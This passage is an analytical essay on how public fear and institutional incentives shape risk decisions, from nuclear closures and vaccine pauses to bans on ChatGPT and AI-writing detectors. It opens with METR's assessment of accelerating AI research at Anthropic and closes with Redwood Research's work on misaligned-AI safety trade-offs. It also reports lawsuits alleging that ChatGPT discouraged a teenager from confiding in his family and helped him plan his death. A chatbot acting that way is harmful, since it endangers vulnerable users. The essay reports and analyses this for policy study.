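The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, which would mean that AI alone had raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. Whether Anthropic had reached a threshold of 2 therefore depended partly on whether one counted the whole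 speed-up or only AI's share.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions would make sense either as a way to protect Anthropic's lead or as a way to protect the public, since faster rivals would make the race more dangerous. METR could at least publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence.

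In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the findings as a sign that AI might be fully improving itself within a year, and pointed out that the developers could still choose to stop. He had earlier noted that Anthropic was willing to host outside evaluators on its own, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

Anthropic's position changed within weeks. In an amendment to its prospectus, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that it filed another amendment on November 10, five days after METR's assessment, saying that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. According to a document published the day before, its newest model, Claude Mythos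 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the two statements could both be true, because one concerned a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic made the November declaration without waiting for proof from a current model, which fits its argument that people report danger more readily when doing so does not force them to stop. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* adds some support. He had doubted the Risk Reports would be useful, but changed his mind after the August report disclosed alarming things that Anthropic did not have to reveal.

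But other pressures had changed at the same time. METR had just published its estimate, which would have made a denial harder to defend. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, so leaving this risk out of its prospectus could have led to lawsuits. Investors may have welcomed the news, since faster research could help the company beat its rivals. The August report is a better test of the policy change because Anthropic wrote it before METR's staff began their assessment. The threat of a pause had been gone for about six months by then, and the public version still put the acceleration below the threshold.

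## How public fear distorts institutional decisions

Competition and financial pressure mostly tempt organisations to take too much risk, whereas public fear can make them take too little, or guard against one danger while neglecting a larger one. In the release-or-test example, public alarm led the company to test for a fault that would make the news, but not for an equally harmful one that would stay hidden.

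### Moral panics

The sociologist Stanley Cohen brought the term "moral panic" into wide use with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of trouble at English seaside resorts. At Easter 1964, bored teenagers in Clacton fought, threw stones and broke windows, doing about £500 of damage. Newspapers reported a day of terror. Over the following months, editors, magistrates and politicians treated two youth subcultures, the mods and the rockers, as a danger to society, and that summer Parliament raised the penalties for vandalism.

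Cohen noticed that the reaction reinforced itself. Police began arresting people for minor offences, which gave reporters more to write about, and teenagers travelled to the coast expecting a fight. He called the groups that people blame "folk devils". Clergy, politicians and experts then act as "moral entrepreneurs", explaining what has gone wrong and demanding action.

In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for recognising a moral panic:

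- **Concern:** More people than before worry about some group or behaviour.
- **Hostility:** They treat those responsible as enemies of respectable society.
- **Consensus:** A large part of the public, though not necessarily a majority, agrees that the threat is real.
- **Disproportion:** The alarm is greater than the danger justifies.
- **Volatility:** The alarm arises suddenly and often fades just as fast.

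Surveys and news archives can show most of these, but disproportion is harder to establish. Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggested looking for invented or exaggerated figures, for an equally harmful problem that nobody worries about, and for alarm that rises while the harm stays the same. Checking for any of these signs requires a reasonable estimate of the harm, which is easier to make for broken windows than for a new technology.

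The theory also fits some scares poorly, because people can fear a chemical or a reactor without having a folk devil in mind.

### From a vivid event to official action

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, offered an explanation that also covers these cases. They started from the psychological finding that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. In an availability cascade, repeating a claim makes it more believable, which leads people to keep repeating it.

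One of their examples is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples to keep them from dropping early. In February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an environmental group's warning that Alar could give children cancer. The danger was easy to picture because it involved apples and children. Other outlets repeated the story, and each repetition made it easier to recall.

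Many people had no way to check the claim, so they took other people's worry as evidence. Suppose, for example, that a chemical is harmless, and each resident of a town has independent evidence about it that is right two times out of three. The residents give their opinions in turn. If the first two both think the chemical is dangerous, a third whose own evidence suggests it is safe should still agree with them, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after that. The whole town then agrees because of two people's evidence, and those two will both be wrong one time in nine.

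Doubters then become reluctant to speak because they fear for their reputations. In March 1989, a school that kept serving apples risked looking careless with children's lives, and several large school districts stopped serving them. Scientists who called the danger small could be seen as siding with the chemical industry. As doubters fall silent, agreement seems even wider than it is. Activists, journalists and companies that understand this can start a cascade deliberately.

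Officials come under the same pressure. The Environmental Protection Agency had already been moving slowly towards a ban on Alar and had planned to leave it on the market in the meantime. The manufacturer stopped selling it for use on food that June, before any ban took effect.

The agency continued to classify a breakdown product of Alar as a probable human carcinogen, but it estimated the risk to be well below the campaigners' figure. The cascade therefore exaggerated a danger that may have been real. True claims can spread in the same way, and Kuran and Sunstein accepted that such campaigns sometimes benefit society. To limit the harmful ones, they proposed insulating civil servants more from mass demands for new rules and creating a public scientific database where people could check claims.

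### Why an official may block a good product

An official who doesn't believe a public scare can still have good reason to block a useful product. In an illustration with invented figures, approving a harmful product does the official 10 units of damage, through hostile headlines, hearings and perhaps a lost job. Blocking a good product does only 1 unit, because the people it would have helped seldom find out what they missed.

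If p is the chance that the product is harmful, the official's expected penalty is 10p for approving it and 1 − p for blocking it. The official is better off blocking it when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If both mistakes carried the same penalty, the threshold would be 50%.

Suppose this official reviews 100 products, each with a 20% chance of being harmful. The official blocks them all, which on average keeps 20 harmful products and 80 good ones off the market. If each harmful product would do as much harm as each good one would bring benefit, the public loses four times as much benefit as it avoids in harm.

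A line at 9% can still be right. Some products, if they turned out to be harmful, would do ten times as much damage as they would do good if they were safe, and the public should then want the official to be exactly this cautious. In general, the official blocks when

p > B / (H + B)

where H is the cost to the official of approving something harmful and B is the cost of blocking something good. The incentive is perverse when the ratio of H to B differs from the ratio of the real damage to the real benefit. Public alarm can raise H without changing the damage at all. If H rises from 10 to 30, the line falls to about 3%.

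The same formula can also produce too little caution. Suppose a delay would infuriate a manufacturer and its customers, while any harm would take thirty years to appear. The official's penalty might then be 1 for approving a harmful product and 10 for blocking a safe one, so the official would approve anything with less than a 91% chance of being harmful.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami on March 11, 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Within 14 months, Japan had stopped all its other reactors. Nuclear power had supplied more than a quarter of the country's electricity, and power companies replaced it mainly by burning imported fossil fuels, which cost more.

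Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied how the higher electricity prices after the reactors stopped affected people's health. Prices rose by as much as 38% in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, and far less elsewhere. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell and colleagues estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with a little over a quarter of the population. The evacuation around Fukushima had caused about 1,232 deaths. They concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself.

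But that comparison cannot show whether stopping the reactors was a mistake. Closing other plants could only prevent deaths from another accident, because the evacuation deaths had already happened. The extra deaths from cold should therefore be compared with the deaths another accident would have caused, multiplied by its probability. The version that Neidell and colleagues published in 2021 has a milder title and omits the comparison from its abstract. However, their estimate covers only deaths linked to cold and excludes any harm from the additional air pollution.

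Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but it did not raise the plant's defences. A parliamentary inquiry later blamed the 2011 disaster on collusion between the company, the government and the regulators. In the spring of 2011 nobody knew how many other plants had similar weaknesses, and there was little reason to trust earlier inspections, so it made sense to stop the reactors and check them. The length of the shutdown is harder to defend. By the end of 2024, only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident were running again, although some of the others were too old or too badly damaged to restart.

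### Germany's decision to close its plants

Around 2000, Gerhard Schröder's government negotiated a plan to close every German nuclear reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newest ones into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident, some 250,000 Germans joined protests. Merkel suspended the extension and took eight older reactors offline for testing. By the end of May 2011, the government had decided to keep those eight shut and close the other nine by 2022.

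*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates the cost using a machine-learning model trained on hourly records of electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output. The model predicted how much each plant would have produced with and without the closures. This first version of the paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, with roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

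Jarvis's 2020 doctoral dissertation, *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation*, lowered the estimates, putting the cost at about €3 billion a year. The closures reduced nuclear generation by 56.4 terawatt-hours a year and increased coal generation by 23.5 terawatt-hours and net imports by 14. The main estimate, based on power plants' reported emissions, was about 700 extra deaths a year. A second method, based on air pollution monitors, gave about 370. The version that Jarvis and colleagues published in 2022 put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths.

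The closures also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of nuclear waste. Using earlier estimates of the costs of both, Jarvis valued these benefits at only about €0.2 billion a year. He then calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to break even. Over the 21 years from 2011 to 2032, a cost of €3 billion a year comes to €63 billion. The highest estimates of the cost of Fukushima were around €640 billion. The closures would therefore break even if Germany had otherwise faced a 1 in 10 chance of an accident on that scale, which is far above any serious estimate.

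These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The main estimate assumes that the closures led Germany to build more wind and solar power. If they led to none, coal pollution did more harm but Germany spent less on new equipment, and if they led to twice as much, the reverse was true. The total cost hardly changed in either case.
- The money value of a life matters much more. Jarvis used €2.56 million. A value of €6.7 million, closer to what American regulators use, nearly triples the cost of the deaths.
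- The estimate leaves out climate damage, on the grounds that the European Union caps emissions from power plants, so that extra emissions in Germany should force cuts elsewhere. Counting the extra carbon dioxide would add about €1.1 billion a year.

A defender of the closures could also object to the study's baseline, which is a Germany that kept its reactors running for longer. That had been the policy only since 2010, and the 2011 decision changed much less when compared with Schröder's earlier plan. Germany could also have closed coal plants before nuclear ones, so the deaths came both from the decision to close reactors and from the choice of what to burn instead.

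The German government had much of the relevant evidence. In 2007 *The Lancet* published estimates that coal caused hundreds of times as many deaths as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. In May 2011 Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been. A separate ethics commission still recommended closing the plants within a decade, because it considered a nuclear catastrophe unacceptable however small its probability.

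In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans still supported the closures. Jarvis and colleagues suggested that people overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents and notice deaths from air pollution less, because nobody can trace individual deaths to a particular power station. That fits the availability theory. But the survey can't show how many supporters were mistaken about the risk and how many knew the figures and, like the ethics commission, still minded deaths in a catastrophe more than the same number of scattered deaths.

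### The AstraZeneca suspensions

In March 2021, many European governments had to decide within days whether to suspend the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine against COVID-19. By March 10, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had received reports of blood clots in 30 of the roughly 5 million people who had received it. The agency said this was no more than would be expected among unvaccinated people, and the World Health Organization recommended continuing to use the vaccine. Even so, 17 European Union countries had suspended it by March 16, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, a study of 28 European countries. On March 18, the EMA announced that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of the countries soon resumed using it.

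Critics warned that the suspensions would frighten people away from vaccination during an epidemic. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, tested this by comparing 9 countries that never paused the vaccine with 19 that paused and then resumed it. Before March, vaccination had been rising at a similar pace in both groups, so a gap that opened afterwards would suggest the pause had an effect.

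Jain and Lorgelly found little sign that pausing the AstraZeneca vaccine affected uptake. In the countries that paused, the share of adults who had received a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine was 0.52% lower (p = 0.86), and the share with both doses was 1.49% lower (p = 0.39). For the AstraZeneca vaccine alone, the share of the population with a first dose was 0.56% higher, and the share with both doses was 0.07% lower. None of these differences was statistically significant, and they changed little when Jain and Lorgelly left out the 12 countries that later restricted the vaccine to certain age groups.

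The pause may still have done harm. The study compared so few countries that the margin of error on its first-dose result is roughly six percentage points either way, so it could have missed a moderate fall. News of the pause may also have put people off in countries that never stopped using the vaccine. The comparison did not include Denmark and Norway, which never resumed. A poll taken that week found that more people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain considered the vaccine unsafe than safe. Some may have switched vaccines instead of refusing one. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites research by Deiana and colleagues (2022), who found that Italians moved towards the Pfizer vaccine.

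The German government had specific evidence when it suspended the vaccine. The EMA had compared the total number of blood clots of all kinds, which looked normal. But German regulators had found seven cases of a rare and dangerous clot in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when they would have expected about one. In April the EMA listed unusual clots with low platelet counts as a very rare side effect, and several countries limited the vaccine to older people, who were in much more danger from COVID-19.

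### When the alarm is right

By April 2021, people who had called the March suspensions a panic had turned out to be partly wrong. In *Moral Panic, Moral Imagination* (2026), the education writer Audrey Watters argues more broadly that people use the phrase "moral panic" to dismiss critics of technology, especially those who worry about children's use of it. She says the label makes a moral objection look like hysteria, implies that the critic is against science, and encourages everyone else to stop worrying when there may be a lot to worry about.

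She is right that the label does not show whether a fear is justified. Earlier generations worried needlessly about comic books, but that is not evidence about whether a new product is safe. Her essay does not try to measure how often such alarms prove justified, which one would need to know to decide how much weight to give a new alarm.

The best-known attempt at a count is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013), which mostly describes warnings that governments ignored. In one case, a British factory inspector reported the effects of asbestos on workers' health in 1898, and Britain finally banned it in 1999. The first volume's editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

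Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reviews 88 cases that other writers had described as regulatory overreactions. It counts a case as a false alarm only if a regulator acted and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and in another third the science was unsettled. In most of the remaining cases, regulators had never acted, the activity was dangerous in some other way, or the precaution had replaced one risk with another.

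Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count shows that critics of regulation had called many real dangers imaginary. Because they started from a list of disputed cases, not a sample of all precautions, it does not show that only 4 in 88 precautions are excessive. Their definition of a false alarm is also narrow. It would exclude Germany's nuclear closures, because reactors carry some risk, no matter how many people died from coal smoke instead. It also excludes the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, because regulators kept the vaccine in use, although many parents refused it and measles returned. Some of the undecided cases have since become clearer. For example, a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

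Another objection to treating public fear as a mistake for experts to correct is that disputes about risk are partly disputes about how people want to live. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) made this argument in *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein. They accepted that expert cost-benefit analysis might keep some bitter cultural conflicts out of the law, but they wanted procedures that were both rational and accountable to the public. On this view, an official shielded from public pressure might avoid some bad decisions, but might also overrule people whose values differ from the experts'.

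### A test of proportion

Four questions can help a reader judge whether a reaction was proportionate without deciding first whether to call it a panic:

1. What evidence did the decision-makers have at the time?
2. What would acting cost, including any new dangers it created?
3. What would waiting cost if the warning were true?
4. How easily could they reverse the step?

*Precautions against What?* (Sunstein, 2005) points out that nobody can be cautious about everything, because precautions create hazards of their own. People tend to notice the hazard that comes to mind most easily.

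The fourth matters because a step that is easy to reverse needs less evidence to justify it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a product has a 10% chance of being harmful. Leaving a harmful product on sale would do society 100 units of harm, so doing nothing does 10 units on average. Permanently banning a safe product would do 30 units, and there is a 90% chance that this one is safe, so a ban does 27 units on average. A two-week suspension does 2 units, and tests during those two weeks will show whether the product is harmful. The suspension is by far the best choice, even though the evidence is much too weak to justify a ban.

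| Decision | Evidence at the time | Cost of acting | Cost of waiting | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany takes eight reactors offline for tests, March 2011 | A major accident in Japan, and doubt about whether German plants had similar faults | Lost electricity for some months | A small chance of a catastrophe | Yes |
| Germany decides to close all its reactors, May 2011 | A review that found German plants better protected than Fukushima | €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths | A small chance of a catastrophe until the 2030s | Only with difficulty |
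| Germany suspends the AstraZeneca vaccine, March 2021 | Seven rare clots where about one was likely | Delayed vaccinations during an epidemic | More cases of a rare but often fatal clot | Yes |
| The United States vaccinates against swine flu, 1976 | An outbreak at one army base | Money, and a paralysing illness in some of those vaccinated | Possibly a deadly pandemic | Not for people already vaccinated |

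Germany's nuclear safety tests in March 2011 are easy to justify, but permanently closing the plants is much harder unless one gives great weight to avoiding a catastrophe. Suspending the COVID-19 vaccine is a closer call, because some people caught the disease while they waited. In 1976, some experts suggested a better option for swine flu, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the virus began to spread. The US government instead vaccinated more than 40 million people, and the pandemic never came.

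A step that is reversible in principle may still last too long. An official who lifts a suspension takes the blame if something then goes wrong, so the 10-to-1 ratio in the illustration applies again, and keeping the suspension is safer for the official. One remedy is to announce at the start what evidence would end the suspension and when a decision is due. Most European countries resumed the AstraZeneca vaccine within about a week, once the EMA had published its review, whereas Japan had no set date for a decision on its reactors.

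## Institutional reactions to fear of AI

### How worried people are

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several commentators expected a moral panic. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, looked for one in the Netherlands. Between January and October 2023 they asked a panel of Dutch adults four times whether they had heard of ChatGPT, how much it would affect society, and whether it would make society better or worse. The first wave had 1,212 usable respondents and the last had 750. They also collected 2,056 news articles about ChatGPT from the same months and used a language model to sort the sentences that mentioned it into positive, neutral and negative.

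They found no panic about ChatGPT. The share of people who had heard of it rose from 56% to 88%, but opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 1 (it will make society worse) to 7 (better), the average was 3.58 at the start, 3.32 in the spring and 3.59 at the end. The overall tone of the news stayed about the same, and the share of negative sentences fell. People who saw more coverage were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed, but the tone of their usual news sources had no measurable effect on what they thought of it.

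An average below 4 still means people were slightly pessimistic. The panel was not a random sample, and the study ended before many children used chatbots. Dubèl and colleagues thought a panic might still come, because earlier panics were often about young people.

According to the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in June 2025. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50% each, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. American concern jumped once and then stayed about level, whereas moral panics usually fade quickly. But Pew's question doesn't cover what people are worried about, so the results can't be used to judge whether the worry is excessive.

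Some writers separate panic from legitimate concern by looking at how people talk. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026) contrasts speculative fears with problems that people can identify and fix. However, it lists job losses and biased algorithms under both, so whether a concern counts as panic seems to depend partly on whether the speaker offers a solution. It is more useful to look at what particular institutions did and what they knew at the time.

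### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, their payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. PBS NewsHour's *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2023) quotes the authority as saying the order would last "until ChatGPT respects privacy". The Garante also argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models.

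In its April 12 announcement, *ChatGPT*, Garante privacy set out the conditions for lifting the block. OpenAI had until April 30 to publish a clear notice about its use of data, let people object to that use, and ask new users to declare their age. It also had to introduce a system by the end of September to keep out children under 13 and teenagers without a parent's consent. ChatGPT returned on April 28 with more information about data and new ways to opt out, DW reported.

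The best-known estimate of the harm the block did came out while it was still in force. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using public records from GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the block.

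That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of software that others can download. On an average day, about 2.4% of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the block reduced that share by about 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly, nor did releases by programmers who listed no organisation. The drop in releases had disappeared by the third day.

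A larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), has since replaced this one. It followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it. Overall output did not change significantly, but Italian users closed fewer issues, which are reported bugs and other tasks on a project's to-do list. Their chance of closing one on a given day fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of 1.4%.

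Less experienced programmers, meaning those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The ChatGPT of early 2023 may have distracted beginners, or often given them wrong answers that they could not recognise. Eight working days are too few to show the effect of a long ban, and Italians could still use other AI tools or get around the block. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped as soon as the block began.

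Financial data suggest a higher cost. Shares of Italian companies in the industries most exposed to generative AI returned 8.7% less than similar European shares during the block, according to research described by Washington University in St. Louis's news service (WashU, 2023). Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues also found, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, that Italian financial analysts used AI less and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. The gap in returns seems too large to result only from losing one easily replaced tool for four weeks, so investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI for much longer.

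In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Among other things, it alleged that OpenAI still lacked a proper age-verification system and had not run the campaign ordered in 2023. A Rome court annulled the decision on March 18, 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It held that the authority should have handed over the case because Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority for OpenAI in February 2024. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the rules. Three years after the block, the Italian case had still not settled whether the authority's main complaints were correct.

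### New York's two school bans

New York City's public schools added ChatGPT to their list of restricted websites within weeks of its release, citing cheating. Los Angeles and other large districts blocked it too, according to Education Week (2023). In May 2023 New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the policy. He wrote in Chalkbeat, an education news site, that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students.

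The first ban was milder than it sounded. Schools could ask for access, as they could for YouTube, and students could still use ChatGPT at home, where they do most of their homework. The ban could therefore do little about the cheating that had prompted it, but it showed the public that the district was concerned. By Banks's count, more than 1,000 news articles covered the decision.

In September 2026 New York City announced a much broader restriction, a one-year pause on students' use of generative AI through eighth grade, the year in which most turn 14 (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). It covers about 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's students. High schools may make limited use of AI, and there are exceptions for students with disabilities and those learning English. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, credits parents' campaigning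 for the change, and Klein (2026), in *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*, describes it as part of a growing national movement. Days before classes began, the city had not made clear which tools the pause covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

By then there was better evidence that AI could harm learning. In a trial of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some students a standard chatbot for mathematics practice. Those students solved 48% more practice problems but did 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A second version, designed to give hints instead of answers, largely avoided the harm. The trial supports caution about chatbots that do the work for students, but not a ban on every kind of AI tutor. Its students were also older than those covered by New York's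 pause.

The one-year limit sets a date for reconsidering the decision. The city will learn much more from that year if it compares students' results in similar schools with and without AI tools. Otherwise, officials will have to decide in 2027 with little more evidence than they had in 2026.

### Software that claims to detect AI writing

Many schools and universities chose to look for AI-written work instead of blocking the tools. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023. By OpenAI's own figures, it recognised only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. OpenAI warned against using it as the main evidence for a decision and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

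Suppose that students hand in 1,000 essays and that AI wrote 100 of them. A detector with OpenAI's error rates would flag 26 of the AI-written essays and 81 of the 900 that students wrote themselves, so about three-quarters of the accusations would be false.

Even an AI detector with a low error rate can lead to many false accusations against students. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to find plagiarism, added AI detection in April 2023 and said it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of documents. Vanderbilt University switched the feature off that August. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so a 1% error rate could have led to about 750 false accusations in a year.

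Detectors also wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 English-proficiency essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they classified most essays by American eighth-graders correctly. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choice sound more native, the false-positive rate fell to about 12%, so students who had written their own essays could reduce their risk of being flagged by using AI to revise them.

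The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and some students waited months for their results. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. A senior manager said the figures were substantially overstated but accepted that reports of misconduct had risen.

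An AI-writing detector can appeal to a university even if it works badly, because it shows employers and students that the university is acting. Few people learn about a false accusation, while a cheating scandal can reach the newspapers. Universities therefore have an incentive to use detectors to avoid blame, though this does not prove that any particular university bought one for that reason. Many lecturers were also facing large amounts of AI-written work and had no better tool.

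Some detectors have since improved. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested several in 2025 and found that one, Pangram, made almost no errors on passages of medium length or longer. The earlier results show that universities used detectors to punish students without measuring the detectors' errors on their own students' work, not that detection is impossible.

### Restrictions after deaths linked to chatbots

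In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

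Deaths among chatbot users are not enough to show that chatbots raise the risk of suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. Many would have been in danger without ChatGPT, and some may have been helped by it. Researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use chatbots to estimate the overall effect.

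Conversation records can still reveal a fault in the product. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This was good evidence that the specific fault needed repair, even without an estimate of how many people it had harmed.

Several restrictions followed:

- OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In January 2026 it began estimating which ChatGPT users were under 18, so that it could give them stricter settings.
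- Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.
- A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion chatbots to have procedures for dealing with suicidal users. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. By settling, the companies avoided trials that could have tested the claims about what caused the deaths.

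OpenAI began estimating users' ages more than two years after the Italian authority's deadline for age checks. That demand looked more important after the deaths of Setzer and Raine than it had when Italy blocked ChatGPT, when critics could easily see it as a bureaucratic detail. Earlier age checks on ChatGPT might not have changed either case, because Setzer used a different service and Raine, who was 16, could have used ChatGPT with a parent's permission.

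The new limits also have drawbacks. Some teenagers use chatbots for company or to talk about problems they hide from adults. If one service excludes them, they may stop using chatbots, find help elsewhere or move to a less careful service. Age checks can also misclassify adults, who may then have to submit a photograph or identity document. A company can count the accounts it has restricted, but it cannot tell from that count whether the young people using them are safer.

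### Which reactions were proportionate?

The table applies the same four questions that the previous section asked about reactors and vaccines.

| Decision | Evidence at the time | Cost of acting | Cost of waiting | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy blocks ChatGPT, 2023 | A confirmed data leak and no age checks | Four weeks without the service, with little measured effect on programmers | More personal data used on a disputed legal basis | Yes |
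| New York schools block ChatGPT, 2023 | Fear of cheating, with almost no research | Lost chances to teach students about AI | Little, since most cheating could happen at home | Yes |
| New York schools pause AI up to eighth grade, 2026 | Some evidence of harm, mostly from older students | A year without possibly useful tutoring | Possibly weaker learning | Yes, with a review after a year |
| Universities use AI detectors, from 2023 | Known error rates, some of them very high | False accusations | More undetected cheating | The software is, but a penalty may not be |
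| Character.AI restricts minors, 2025 | Deaths and conversation records, but no estimate of the overall effect | Lost company and support for some teenagers | Possibly more deaths | Yes |

Universities' use of AI-detection software is the clearest case of fear leading to a worse decision. OpenAI had published its detector's poor results from the start, and universities could have used other methods, such as asking students to explain their work in person. That takes more staff time, but staff don't have to rely on a program's guess to decide whether a student has cheated.

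Fear led OpenAI to make a needed correction to safeguards that weakened in long conversations. Italy's block also produced some lasting improvements in how OpenAI informed users, with fairly minor downsides. A threat to block the service in 30 days might have achieved the same without interrupting it, although OpenAI might have taken it less seriously.

Nobody measured how the first New York ban affected cheating or learning, so Banks's reversal is not evidence that it failed. The effects of excluding minors from chatbots are also unknown, but the case for acting before they are known is stronger than it was for the school ban, because the possible harm includes death, which is irreversible, while a company can restore a teenager's access later.

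### When developers try to satisfy outsiders

Public pressure can also change which safety measures a developer chooses. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* starts from the common assumption that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and will choose the measures that reduce the danger most within that limit. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to limit the danger from misaligned AI, argues that this assumption holds for a developer that shares the concern but is in a hurry, and that it can also hold when safety-minded employees negotiate directly, since they can choose which measures to ask for.

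The assumption fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, poorly informed staff or the public, because the developer then does what will satisfy them. An outside assessor, for example, has to concentrate on risks that can be explained to an audience, so the developer concentrates on those too. Redwood warns that the effort may go into "safety theater" or unrelated problems.

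An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. A chatbot company can choose among four measures:

| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented | Public approval gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor long conversations for danger | $6 million | 30 | 5 |
| Test the model on conversations with distressed users | $4 million | 16 | 6 |
| Create a celebrity advisory council | $6 million | 4 | 25 |
| Show a warning every hour | $4 million | 2 | 20 |

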